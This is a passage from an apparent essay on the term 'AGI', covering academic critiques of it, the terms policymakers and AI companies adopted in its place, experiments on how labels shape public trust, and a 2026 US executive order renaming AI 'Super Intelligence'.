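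Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the first the "illusion of consensus", in which researchers use the same word and assume that they want the same thing. They argue that the damage comes from overlooking the disagreement, not from the disagreement itself, and cite the view that argument about "privacy" helps the idea adapt to new technology.

The second trap is "supercharging bad science". An experiment can't fail if nobody has said what would count as failure. A vague goal also encourages grand descriptions, as when researchers treated a model's ability to link objects to their visual context as evidence of "imagination". And it lets researchers present exploratory findings as if they had predicted them.

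"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about values as purely technical. Deciding which abilities count as intelligence involves judging which abilities people should want. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues include Legg and Hutter's universal measure in this criticism. The measure's weights can make a simple puzzle count for more than caring for a sick child.

In a "goal lottery", people adopt a goal because of money, fashion or luck. Deep learning revived in the 2010s, after decades of neglect by gatekeepers, partly because suitable computer chips were available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work reflects incentives more than scientific merit. They are also sceptical of the ARC tests, which they expect to become another leaderboard for companies to compete on.

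"Generality debt" takes its name from technical debt, the extra work programmers store up when they choose a quick fix. Generality debt builds up when developers call a system general and put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and success on tasks absent from training. Gebru and Torres write that engineers normally test a product's safety under "standard operating conditions", which is hard to do if its makers advertise it for every environment.

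The last trap, "normalised exclusion", is about who chooses the goal. Proponents of AGI imagine systems that would serve everyone, but only a few companies can afford the computing power to build them. Experts in other fields often have little say, even when the stated aim is to replace them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many highly specific goals at once and giving a larger role to other disciplines and to the people affected. They suggest, for instance, dividing computing power more evenly among different lines of research. A hospital might ask for a program that detects a particular infection two hours earlier without raising more false alarms. Doctors could tell whether the program worked, and patients could dispute whether it was the right priority.

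Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that a better definition of AGI would not be enough, because the words "general" and "intelligence" raise such high expectations that the public will ignore any careful definition. They concede that Morris and colleagues avoid the first trap, and that other careful definitions might avoid more of them. Brockman's use of "AGI era" supports their argument, since newspapers had to supply the definition he left out.

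Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also say that one unifying goal conflicts with having many goals. This is less persuasive, because a field can fund a large project and many small ones. Their example is deep learning, which gatekeepers once dismissed. Gatekeepers dismissed general AI too, so someone who wants a variety of goals has reason to keep it as one of them. If the field must have a single aim, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is vaguer than most definitions of AGI, and researchers would have to break it down into specific aims, as they would with AGI.

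The paper supports its case with examples but doesn't compare research that uses the term with similar research that doesn't, so it is unclear how much would improve if researchers dropped the word. Companies would still chase high scores and own most of the computers.

### Judging a word by its users

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) writes that excitement about AGI "is white hot, and that makes me suspicious". Such suspicion is reasonable when a listener has to rely on the speaker's word. If the head of an AI company says that an unreleased model is close to AGI, the listener should allow for the company's interest in saying so. A computer-checked proof doesn't require this allowance, because anyone can run the check.

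The origin of a belief also matters when the person would hold the belief whether or not it was true. If someone needed a new faith after losing an old one and would have expected a superhuman machine whatever the evidence, their confidence is not evidence for or against the machine's arrival. People who never lost a faith may expect it for better reasons.

Judging a *concept* by its origin requires that the objectionable assumption be part of what the concept now means. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and developed the statistical measure of correlation. Economists can use correlation without sharing his views, because the calculation doesn't depend on them. A scale that ranked the worth of human groups by test scores would be different, because that ranking would be its purpose.

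Most definitions of AGI pass this test. The levels of Morris and colleagues don't require anyone to upload a mind, settle space or breed cleverer children. The charter's emphasis on economic value is open to dispute, but readers can see it in the wording without knowing anything about OpenAI's founders. A stronger objection would be that the idea of a single "general intelligence", which Legg's term deliberately echoed, encourages people to rank minds on one scale. Reporting separate abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues do alongside their total, would address this.

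Rejecting "AGI" because of the people who use it would also mean rejecting two of the most useful alternatives, "PASTA" and "transformative AI". Karnofsky, who proposed both, co-founded a foundation close to effective altruism, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.

Members of the criticised communities make the same mistake. Brennan ends by tracing Torres's criticism to a "complete rejection of technological progress". Even if that describes Torres accurately, it has no bearing on whether Yudkowsky influenced OpenAI. Andreessen made the mistake more crudely after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026. The man charged had cited Yudkowsky's influence, and Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", with a picture of Charles Manson. Yudkowsky condemned the violence, and a crime by one of his readers is not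 evidence about how dangerous AI is.

The origins of AGI deserve more attention when it is treated as a goal than when it is treated as a concept. When a few people commit enormous sums and much of a country's electricity to building it, the public can fairly ask who they are, what future they want and who else had a say. Testing a machine can't answer these questions, because they are about who has the right to decide.

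### Objections that the 2026 results weaken

Several claims that critics made in 2025 about what AI could do now look wrong. Hanna and Bender described chatbots as proficient only at predicting words, and treated the idea that they could do science autonomously as part of the myth. AI Now cited scholars who held that large models can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already created. OpenAI's Yang–Mills result is hard to reconcile with either view. Calling that proof a remix would make most human mathematics a remix too. People still choose the projects and correct much of the work, so it remains debatable whether AI does science autonomously.

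AI Now also relied on a 2025 survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Progress since then makes that pessimism look less secure but doesn't refute it, because developers have changed their methods as well as scaling them up, and by the charter's standard AGI probably hasn't arrived. Citing the figure is also awkward in an argument that AGI has no clear meaning, because if the word is too vague to use, nobody can say what the 76% were doubting.

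AI Now also called difficult exams poor proxies for promises such as curing cancer, because they test only clear questions with definite answers. The results support this criticism. Astra is far better at mathematics than at ordinary research work, so a high exam score doesn't justify a promise about hospitals or the climate.

Critics of the ideology disagree about whether AGI is feasible. Hanna and Bender treat it as a myth, whereas Torres fears that even the best outcome of the race would sideline and eliminate humanity. Machines could hardly do that unless they were very capable, so better AI results make Torres's fear more plausible and Hanna and Bender's dismissal less so. Those results don't change the history of transhumanism. They somewhat weaken Heaven's comparison of AGI to a conspiracy theory, because independent testers have confirmed part of what believers in AGI predicted, which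 seldom happens with conspiracy theories.

Among the six traps, generality debt now looks less harmful in one respect, since a general model has become excellent at specialised mathematics, though nobody knows whether the same money would have achieved more if researchers had spent it on specific problems. The illusion of consensus has become more harmful now that people are making decisions about real systems. The complaint about exclusion grows more serious as the systems improve, since a few companies are choosing the goals for machines that could affect almost everyone's work.

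## How reputation decides which term gets used

When someone disreputable uses a term, it can put an audience off everyone else who uses it, even though the term's definition is no less correct. People who want to persuade a minister or an investor therefore consider whom a term brings to mind as well as what it means. Goffman's account of stigma suggests that some will accept a less exact word so that their audience will listen.

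Suppose an adviser is briefing 100 officials about AI that could do most office work. If the adviser says "AGI", 60 officials think of science fiction and stop paying attention, and three-quarters of the other 40 picture the right kind of system. If the adviser says "advanced AI", 90 keep listening, but only half of them picture the right system. With these invented numbers, the shares of officials who understand are

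$$\text{AGI: } 0.4\times 0.75=0.30 \qquad\qquad \text{advanced AI: } 0.9\times 0.5=0.45$$

The vaguer term works better here, and it works better still with a definition. If the definition helps 80% of the 90 listening officials picture the right system, 72 of them understand. A law is different because companies have to obey it whatever they think of its vocabulary, and one misreading can become a loophole.

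Both kinds of motive were already present when the field was named. Tewari notes that McCarthy wanted to set his research apart from cybernetics, and McCarthy later wrote that he also wanted to avoid having to either accept Norbert Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

Speakers can also use different words for different audiences. According to *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026), some AI companies planned to say "SI", the Trump administration's name for AI, when they met the president or worked with federal agencies. Others did not expect the name to catch on anywhere else.

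### Terms for talking to governments

In 2023, people who wanted governments to act on extreme risks from AI compared the available terms, looking for ones that identified the right systems without needlessly putting off officials and other non-specialists.

| Term | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Conveys breadth; some developers openly aim for it | Sounds like science fiction; some critics hear marketing; may inspire more people to build it |
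| General-purpose AI | Conveys breadth; sounds less speculative; has weaker links to OpenAI, Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Covers GPT-4 as well as far more capable future systems |
| Frontier AI | Picks out the most capable models of the moment | Leaves out other models that may be dangerous; can make the speaker seem close to industry |
| Advanced AI | Plain and neutral | The speaker has to explain what counts as advanced |
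| Transformative AI | Avoids hype | Jargon; experts understand it differently |
| Superintelligence | Stresses ability far above the human level | Sounds strange to many people; brings Bostrom's book to mind; AI could be dangerous well below this level |

They recommended "advanced AI" as the default and "frontier AI" for discussions of the leading models. They thought "transformative AI" and "superintelligence" were usually worse choices for non-specialists. "Advanced AI" is one of the least exact terms on the list, and its main advantage is that it has few associations. The advice rested largely on personal impressions of how audiences react, so it is better evidence of what speakers worry about than of what officials think.

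The same association can help with one audience and hurt with another. The word "frontier" reminded one person of American expansion and colonialism, but in Washington it also recalls President Kennedy's "New Frontier". A link to OpenAI might make a term sound relevant to some listeners and self-serving to others.

Some of the objections to "AGI" were about meaning. One researcher disliked the term because it sounded specific, yet he didn't know what it referred to. He also worried that it suggested a definite point at which AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe. Another participant preferred "potential future AI systems" when discussing risks that don't exist yet, because the phrase clearly excludes today's models. Avoiding "AGI" therefore doesn't by itself show whether someone wants to be precise, to seem respectable, or both.

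### General-purpose and frontier AI in official texts

The European Union chose "general-purpose AI" for its AI Act. A draft used the term for systems adaptable to a wide range of uses for which they were not specifically designed. The final text defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act imposes stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. This threshold lets the law treat powerful models differently even though its basic term covers much weaker ones.

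The British government chose the term "frontier AI" for the international AI safety summit it hosted in November 2023, using it to mean highly capable general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced models of the day. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the summit, uses "general-purpose AI".

In 2023, GPT-4 was both a general-purpose model and a frontier model. In 2026 it is still general-purpose and can do everything it could do before, but it is no longer near the frontier. The term "frontier AI" is therefore useful for deciding which new models to examine first. It would be a poor basis for permanent safety duties, because they could stop applying to a model once newer ones surpassed it.

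Anderljung and colleagues avoid this problem in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) by defining frontier AI partly by danger, as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A model that is powerful by today's standards would still qualify after better ones overtook it. The paper avoids the term "general-purpose AI" so that readers don't confuse its category with the one in the AI Act, which shows that even a respectable association can be a reason to choose another word.

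In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, warned in the Financial Times about "God-like AI". A few months later he was leading the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Hogarth may not have chosen either name, but both are much milder than "God-like AI", which shows how differently people can describe the same concern in a newspaper and in a public body.

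A term's reputation probably mattered less to the AI Act's drafters than to people giving speeches. The drafters needed a term that covered products already on sale, and a law about AGI would have missed most of those products if courts had taken "AGI" to mean human-level AI.

### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most detailed attempt by a company leader to replace "AGI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes what a good future with "powerful AI" might look like. He has in mind a model, or several models working together, with six properties:

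- **Intelligence.** It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- **Means of working.** It can use text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, as a person working remotely can. It uses them more skilfully than the most capable people in the world.
- **Autonomy.** It can spend hours, days or weeks on a task, asking for clarification when a smart employee would.
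- **No body of its own.** It exists on computers but can control existing robots and laboratory equipment.
- **Numbers and speed.** The computers used for training can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Slow physical processes may still hold them back.
- **Cooperation.** The copies can work on separate tasks or together, and some can specialise.

He summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The fifth property sets powerful AI apart from most definitions of AGI, which describe one system without specifying how many copies exist. A million copies at ten times human speed could do as much thinking in a day as ten million people, if they didn't have to wait for experiments or for one another.

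The list is exact enough to apply to a real model. Astra has helped prove a new theorem, can operate a computer and can work for hours without help. But it lacks the second property, because its work did not meet even Epoch's standard for employees. Astra therefore does not match Amodei's description of powerful AI, which he had thought could arrive as early as 2026, the year Astra was released.

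"Powerful AI" is also a much higher standard than most versions of AGI. Genewein and colleagues would count a system that matched the median adult at most mental tasks as AGI, but it would fall far short of Amodei's "country of geniuses". "As smart as a Nobel Prize winner" is also an imperfect measure, since no test ranks novelists and biologists on one scale, and "most relevant fields" leaves the choice of fields open.

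In a footnote, Amodei says he avoids "AGI" because he finds it imprecise and thinks it has gathered "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". The imprecision explains why he listed six properties, but not why he chose a new name. "Powerful" is no more exact than "general", and he could have attached the same list to "AGI". He also offered "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", which describes the system's abilities more specifically, but he used the vaguer "powerful AI" throughout the essay.

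The essay's introduction suggests that tone mattered a great deal to Amodei. He writes that he is often put off by people who talk about the world after AGI as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He also complains that discussions of radical futures often dwell on uploaded minds and space travel, which makes people take the claims less seriously. He adds that his objection is not about whether such technologies are possible.

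Both motives appear again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay on risks. He repeats the definition to be precise about the level of AI he is discussing. He also criticises prominent voices of 2023 and 2024 for language that sounded like religion or science fiction, which he thinks contributed to a backlash. He seems to use the definition for precision and to have chosen the name mostly for its tone.

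The new name did not remove the associations. The Decoder wrote that a world without disease and with doubled lifespans still reads like a utopia, and noted that Anthropic was looking for investors when the first essay appeared. Amodei ends that essay by discussing a science-fiction novel by Iain M. Banks, and admits in a footnote that this breaks his own rule not to make the essay about science fiction.

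Some readers also changed Amodei's term "powerful AI" back to "AGI". The Decoder's headline had him saying that *AGI* was possible in 2026, and manuhortet, in *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei*, wrote of "AGI (or powerful AI, as he calls it)". Readers who make this substitution may apply Amodei's forecast to a much weaker kind of system than his six properties describe.

### The company names of 2025

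In 2025 other technology leaders also grew less enthusiastic about "AGI". According to Fortune (2025), Altman called it "not a super-useful term", and the AI researcher Andrew Ng and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, called it "overhyped". Eric Schmidt predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by the summer he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

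Digitpatrox's *Even the AI companies are tired of talking about AGI*, a repost of Hayden Field's December 2025 article for The Verge, argues that the companies' new names still mean essentially the same thing as AGI. This is only partly right. A program that diagnoses illness better than every doctor but does nothing else shows some of the differences:

| Name | Stated meaning | Stated minimum ability | Does the diagnosis program qualify? |
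|---|---|---|---|
| Personal superintelligence (Meta) | AI that helps each person pursue their own goals | None | Unclear |
| Humanist superintelligence (Microsoft) | Very advanced AI that always serves people, tends to be specialised and has limited autonomy | "Incredibly advanced" | Yes, if people can control it |
| Useful general intelligence (Amazon) | AI that makes people smarter and gives them more control | None | No, because it is not general |
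| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | Amodei's six properties | Above the best people in most fields | No |

Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta had to build for general intelligence. By 30 July he had changed the aim to superintelligence for everyone, in a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that this would help people achieve their goals, create things, have adventures and be better friends. He contrasted this aim with that of rivals who, he wrote, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output".

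The letter is mainly about who should control superintelligence and what it should be for. It doesn't state how capable the system must be, and a simple program that reminds someone to call a friend already serves one of the listed purposes, so Zuckerberg's claim that superintelligence is "in sight" is hard to check from the letter alone. Meta's annual report for investors was more definite, defining superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence, but this definition doesn't specify which humans or which tasks.

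Microsoft's term, "humanist superintelligence", changes what kind of system counts as superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" and proposes AI that works on particular problems within limits. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, gives the example of medicine, where the company's diagnostic system had solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases. Most researchers would call such a system superhuman but narrow, whereas he calls it a step towards "medical superintelligence". Another of his examples, a companion that helps everyone learn, plan and work, is much harder to describe as narrow.

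The definition also requires the AI *always* to work in people's service, a promise about behaviour that no test of ability could verify. Suleyman acknowledges that nobody has given him a reassuring answer about how to guarantee that superintelligence is safe. The name "humanist" therefore describes Microsoft's hopes for the system more than any property a tester could measure.

Amazon's term has the most unusual idea behind it. In the talk *Useful General Intelligence*, Perszyk (2025), a cognitive scientist at the company's San Francisco AGI lab, argues that general intelligence emerges when minds interact, mostly through language, and cannot exist inside a single machine. She wants to judge AI by its effects on users, including their creativity, productivity and strategic thinking, and not only by what the model can do.

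The product she presented was much more modest. It could search a website for flats, put the results into a table and look up the cycling distance from each flat to the nearest railway station. In principle, researchers could test her idea by comparing people who use such a tool with people who don't. But a spreadsheet might also pass if it made its users better at planning, so the test would show usefulness, not general intelligence.

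Amazon set up the lab in December 2024 and kept "AGI" in its name. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* reports that the company closed it about 18 months later, during layoffs. Amazon said it was focusing on the work that mattered most to customers. Nothing suggests the name contributed to the closure, but without a team behind it, "useful general intelligence" has little chance of becoming a common term.

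### Reasons other than reputation

Field's article attributes the renaming to the vagueness of the term "AGI", public fear of very powerful AI, and the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. It quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as saying that the difficulty of the problem "varies by factors of a trillion" depending on the definition. As signs of public fear, it mentions hunger strikes and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Warnings about the technology had seemed to attract investors before the public turned against them.

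Microsoft's contract with OpenAI explains its choice of term better than reputation does. Suleyman was already talking about "humanist superintelligence" in July 2025. Siegler points out in *The Endless Rebranding of AI* that the contract then barred Microsoft from working on AGI on its own. Another word might have let the company return to advanced research. The new agreement came in October, and Microsoft announced its superintelligence team on 6 November. In *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) link the team to the end of the limits on Microsoft's AGI work.

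Public fear may still have influenced how Microsoft presented the new name. Its website placed the words "Approachable Intelligence" above soft colours, paintings and photographs of nature. These choices were most likely meant to reassure people, since they don't define the technology or satisfy a contract.

Meta had no such contract. It had suffered setbacks with its Llama models and other labs were ahead, so it had an ordinary commercial reason to say it was doing something different. Zuckerberg told an interviewer that personal superintelligence was "a different thing than what the other labs are doing". Anthropic is the clearest example of reputation affecting which term gets used, because Amodei said that it influenced his choice.

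### How "superintelligence" became a brand

In 2023, people advising on policy language considered "superintelligence" even riskier than "AGI" for a general audience, because it sounded like science fiction and would annoy critics who wanted attention on the harms of existing systems. Within two years, some of the world's richest companies had put the term in the names of their teams.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was early to adopt the term "superintelligence". When he left OpenAI, he named his new company Safe Superintelligence. Siegler recounts that Altman also began using the term more often while the meaning of "AGI" was causing tension between OpenAI and Microsoft, although he later returned to "AGI". Meta then created Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited Daniel Gross, who had been chief executive of Sutskever's company.

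The word had practical advantages by then. Ownership of OpenAI's technology did not depend on it, so executives could use it without appearing to make a legal claim. It also named a goal that was still ahead, and a company that hopes to attract researchers or investors has little reason to promise something that may already exist. Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told CNBC in January 2026 that "by some definitions" AI had already surpassed AGI.

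The audience for "superintelligence" had changed too. An official might associate the word with Bostrom's warnings, while a researcher with an offer from Meta might associate it with an ambitious project and an enormous budget. Money had already helped to make "AGI" respectable after OpenAI's launch, and it probably helped "superintelligence" in the same way. The only evidence for this is the order of events, since nobody seems to have measured what recruits or investors thought of the word before and after the money arrived.

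### Whether new names inherit old problems

If people replace "AGI" only because it is vague, "superintelligence" is a poor choice, since it covers every level of ability far above human. A model a few generations beyond GPT-4 might qualify, and so would a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical AI with the computing power of a gas giant. A claim about what "a superintelligence" could do might be true of the Jupiter brain but absurd if applied to the GPT-4 successor.

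"Superintelligence" is vaguer than "AGI", because definitions of AGI at least compare a machine with some group of people, whereas "superintelligence" has no upper limit. Fortune (2025) called it "a vague term" when it reported Zuckerberg's announcement, and a Wall Street Journal article from the same month treated the two terms as synonyms. "Aligned AI" is also ambiguous. Some people use it for a machine that shares a person's exact values, and others for one that merely obeys ordinary moral rules.

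People who work on AI risk have disagreed about whether the terminology can be improved. One, who had worked in advertising for almost a decade, said that people there also complain about terminology, but it never improves because language doesn't work that way. A critic of the term "superintelligence" replied that lawyers, scientists and analytic philosophers use words more precisely than people who speculate about AI, so the right incentives can help. Someone else answered that scientists are careful mainly in their papers and much looser in lectures and letters.

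In the history of "AGI" and its replacements, precision seems to depend more on the setting than on the word. The AI Act added a number to "general-purpose AI" because companies need to know which duties apply to them, and Meta defined superintelligence in its annual report but not in its public letter. A new name is as vague as the old one if nobody defines it, and readers may ignore a definition even when there is one, as some did with "powerful AI".

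A new term can also take on unwanted associations from the people who adopt it. If Anthropic stops saying "AGI", listeners who distrust the company's motives may distrust its replacement term too. "General-purpose AI" has largely avoided this, perhaps because legislators made it familiar rather than companies with something to sell.

### The return of "AGI"

"AGI" stayed in use despite the renaming. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) found 29 companies that had used AGI-related language in filings with the US securities regulator since January 2023. Of these, 21 first did so after June 2025, while technology leaders were publicly turning away from the term. Twenty-nine is still a small number compared with the 437 of 515 companies in two major stock indexes (about 85%) that mentioned AI in their annual reports in 2026.

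These counts show that a word can spread among ordinary businesses while the leading laboratories are looking for alternatives. They don't show that more companies want to build AGI, because a company may mention it only to warn investors about competition or new laws. They also don't measure how many companies have stopped using the term.

Several leaders also returned to the term "AGI". In March 2026, Jensen Huang said that AGI had already been achieved (Kahn, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, 2026). In August, Google's leaders signalled that it was within reach, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Demis Hassabis, a Nobel Prize winner at Google, has said publicly that people are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", though in Nilsson's day talk of a singularity could get a researcher ridiculed.

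Brockman's "AGI era" followed in September, when the contract with Microsoft was no longer a reason to avoid the term. "AGI" also had an advantage over all the newer names because journalists already knew that reaching it was supposed to be historic. An announcement that "useful general intelligence" had arrived would have needed an explanation.

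## What the public hears in these names

People who avoid saying "AGI" in front of officials or investors are guessing how the audience would react. Researchers can test these guesses by describing the same system to different people under different names. Wording affects even specialists' answers. AI researchers gave much later dates when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation than when it asked about every task. In September 2026 the US government began to call all AI "Super Intelligence", which gives the public another name to interpret.

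### Experiments with labels

Algorithmic decision-making systems make decisions or help people make them, for example by ranking job applicants. Journalists, officials and researchers may call the same system an algorithm, a computer program or artificial intelligence. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies of such names, with 397 and 622 participants. The choice of term affected what people believed about a system, such as how complex it was, and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

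These results also matter for research methods. If two laboratories test how much people trust the same hiring program, but one calls it "an algorithm" and the other calls it "AI", they could get different answers because of the word alone. Langer and colleagues warned that differences in terminology could make findings harder to replicate.

Newer experiments suggest that names can affect behaviour too. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) compared "algorithm" with "chatbot" in two preregistered studies. Participants consistently preferred the term "algorithm" and were more likely to follow a system with that label.

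It is less clear why participants responded differently to "chatbot" and "algorithm". "Chatbot" suggests a program that holds a conversation and sometimes makes things up, while "algorithm" suggests a fixed calculation, so participants may have pictured two different systems. If so, they were drawing a reasonable conclusion from the name and not just reacting to its tone.

The same problem would affect a comparison of "AI" with "superintelligence". If people fear superintelligence more, it may simply be because they understand the word to mean a more powerful machine. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the word's associations by giving everyone the same description of a system and changing only its name. Any remaining difference in fear or trust would come from those associations. A second version without the description would show what people take each word to mean.

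Neither pair of studies tested the names "AGI" and "superintelligence", so they don't show whether officials would stop listening to someone who used either one. They make it plausible that the choice of name matters, but the effect could be small or differ between audiences. "AGI" might make an engineer think of Legg and Goertzel, while a pensioner might never have heard the term. Experimenters should also ask participants to explain "AGI" in their own words, because people often say they recognise a term that they can't explain.

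A direct test would need a fairly large sample. Suppose the experimenter asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the government should restrict the system, and about half of the participants say yes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ between two names at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{3.92}{d^2}$$

people. A gap of 10 percentage points requires about 390 people per name, and a gap of 5 points requires about 1,570. A study with 622 participants, divided equally among "AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence", would reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points. If such a study found no difference, a smaller but politically important effect could still exist.

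### From a speech to an executive order

President Trump announced the new name on 22 September 2026 (Walker, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, Axios, 2026). He told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

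The voters were people who followed Trump and chose to take part, not a random sample, which at that size would have had a margin of error below half a percentage point. They could not vote to keep "artificial intelligence", and the poll measured which name they liked, not what they thought it meant. According to Stanciuc, the order cites no other consultation.

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's reasons, which are that today's technology far exceeds what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use, and that the most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". The order adds that these systems "amplify human ingenuity" and help Americans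 achieve things that were previously impossible in science, medicine and other fields.

These claims are partly about accuracy, and Trump has called the new name "a much more accurate term". The order is also meant to convey "limitless opportunities", which concerns the technology's image. Improving AI's reputation was probably part of the motive, since Lawler's report for Axios had described the president and technology executives as trying to shed its "toxic branding".

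### What the order covers

The order requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), which tracks how the government carries out the order, also quotes an instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms wherever the order applies.

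The order does not change existing laws, regulations, contracts or grants. It sets no deadline for agencies to switch from the term "AI", and it does not bind Congress, state governments or companies.

The order uses the U.S. Code's definition of "artificial intelligence", which Congress enacted in January 2021. It covers any "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" to meet objectives set by people. It doesn't require the system to be general, to match a person at anything or to use a particular technique.

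In federal documents, the term "Super Intelligence" covers spam filters and satellite navigation programs. A spam filter easily qualifies because it predicts which messages its users want kept out of their inboxes and moves them to another folder. A navigation program does too, because it recommends a route to a destination the driver has chosen.

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. Dickey, a lawyer, explains in *AI by any other name?* (2026) that the proposal also had to cover possible changes to laws that mention AI and any further action the president might need to take. The deadline was 28 November. It is unclear whether Kratsios met it, since he was to send the proposal to the president and could have done so without publishing it. On 6 December, Giella still used the 2021 definition to explain the new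 term.

A new definition could cause more confusion than the new name has. For now, a lawyer can read "SI" in a federal document as "AI". If Congress later reserved "Super Intelligence" for systems that outperform experts, the term would cover spam filters in documents from 2026 but not in later ones, and readers would have to check each document's date to know what it covered. In its alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the law firm Wiley expects that changes could extend to the laws behind federal AI research and technical standards.

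### How agencies made the switch

Agencies adopted the name unevenly. On 2 October AI.gov, the government's AI website, used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence", according to Inside the Suits. By 29 October the site was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI", although the White House menu still had a link labelled "AI.Gov". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, said it was updating its communications.

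Giella found that officials had mostly complied by December but that some pages used both terms. The State Department called Pax Silica, a supply-chain agreement, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down the same page. When the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 projects had "AI" in their names, including the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization (MAESTRO).

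Such mixtures are untidy but mostly harmless, because context shows that both words refer to the same technology. Officials cause more confusion when they apply the new name to the past. The White House fact sheet on the order refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the term became official, and to the previous administration's "SI policies", but it keeps the original title of "America's AI Action Plan". Someone who searches for the March framework by its new name may not find the original, and a historian could wrongly conclude that the Biden administration had a policy on superintelligence.

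The name can also mislead the people a document is meant for. The administration's Super Intelligence Task Force has announced guidance to help companies comply with AI rules. An employer who uses a simple program to sort job applications might reasonably assume that advice from a body with that name was only for OpenAI and its rivals.

### Opposition and voluntary use

The day after Trump signed his order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an opposing one. He ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...". A company that sells the same software to California and to a federal agency may now have to call it AI in its state paperwork and SI in its federal paperwork.

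Dickey expects similar problems for organisations whose contracts, internal policies and supplier questionnaires all use "AI". Suppose a company requires its staff to report any use of AI, and a federal customer asks it to disclose any use of SI. The company can solve this by stating that the two terms mean the same thing, but it would have to revise that statement if Congress redefined SI.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, objected for a different reason. On 1 December he predicted that from the following year Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general, except for the most advanced language models if they have reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or are "close to" it. Like Newsom's order, his comment favors the established name for AI, but it also protects the established meaning of "superintelligence". His exception is vague, though, because people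 who disagree about what a model can do will also disagree about whether it is "close".

Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports a related criticism from some experts, who consider the name more aspirational than accurate. Trump has escalated in response to resistance. In October he asked when The Wall Street Journal would change its usage and promised to ban "AI" from all relevant documents. He has also called people who keep using the old term "the enemy".

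A few business leaders adopted the name voluntarily. On 30 September Michael Dell, who runs the computer maker Dell, titled a post about a product "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence". Two days later Elon Musk wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)", where "fka" means "formerly known as". The explanation in brackets suggests that Musk didn't expect readers to understand the new name by itself. When Trump talked about "SI" in a television interview broadcast on 8 November, the interviewer kept saying "AI".

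### Two meanings of "superintelligence"

The order gave a new meaning to "superintelligence", which *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) calls "an existing term of art". Researchers use the word for AI that is far better than the best people in virtually every field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it in that sense when he recently warned that people could hardly keep control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Officials now use almost the same word for systems without requiring any minimum ability.

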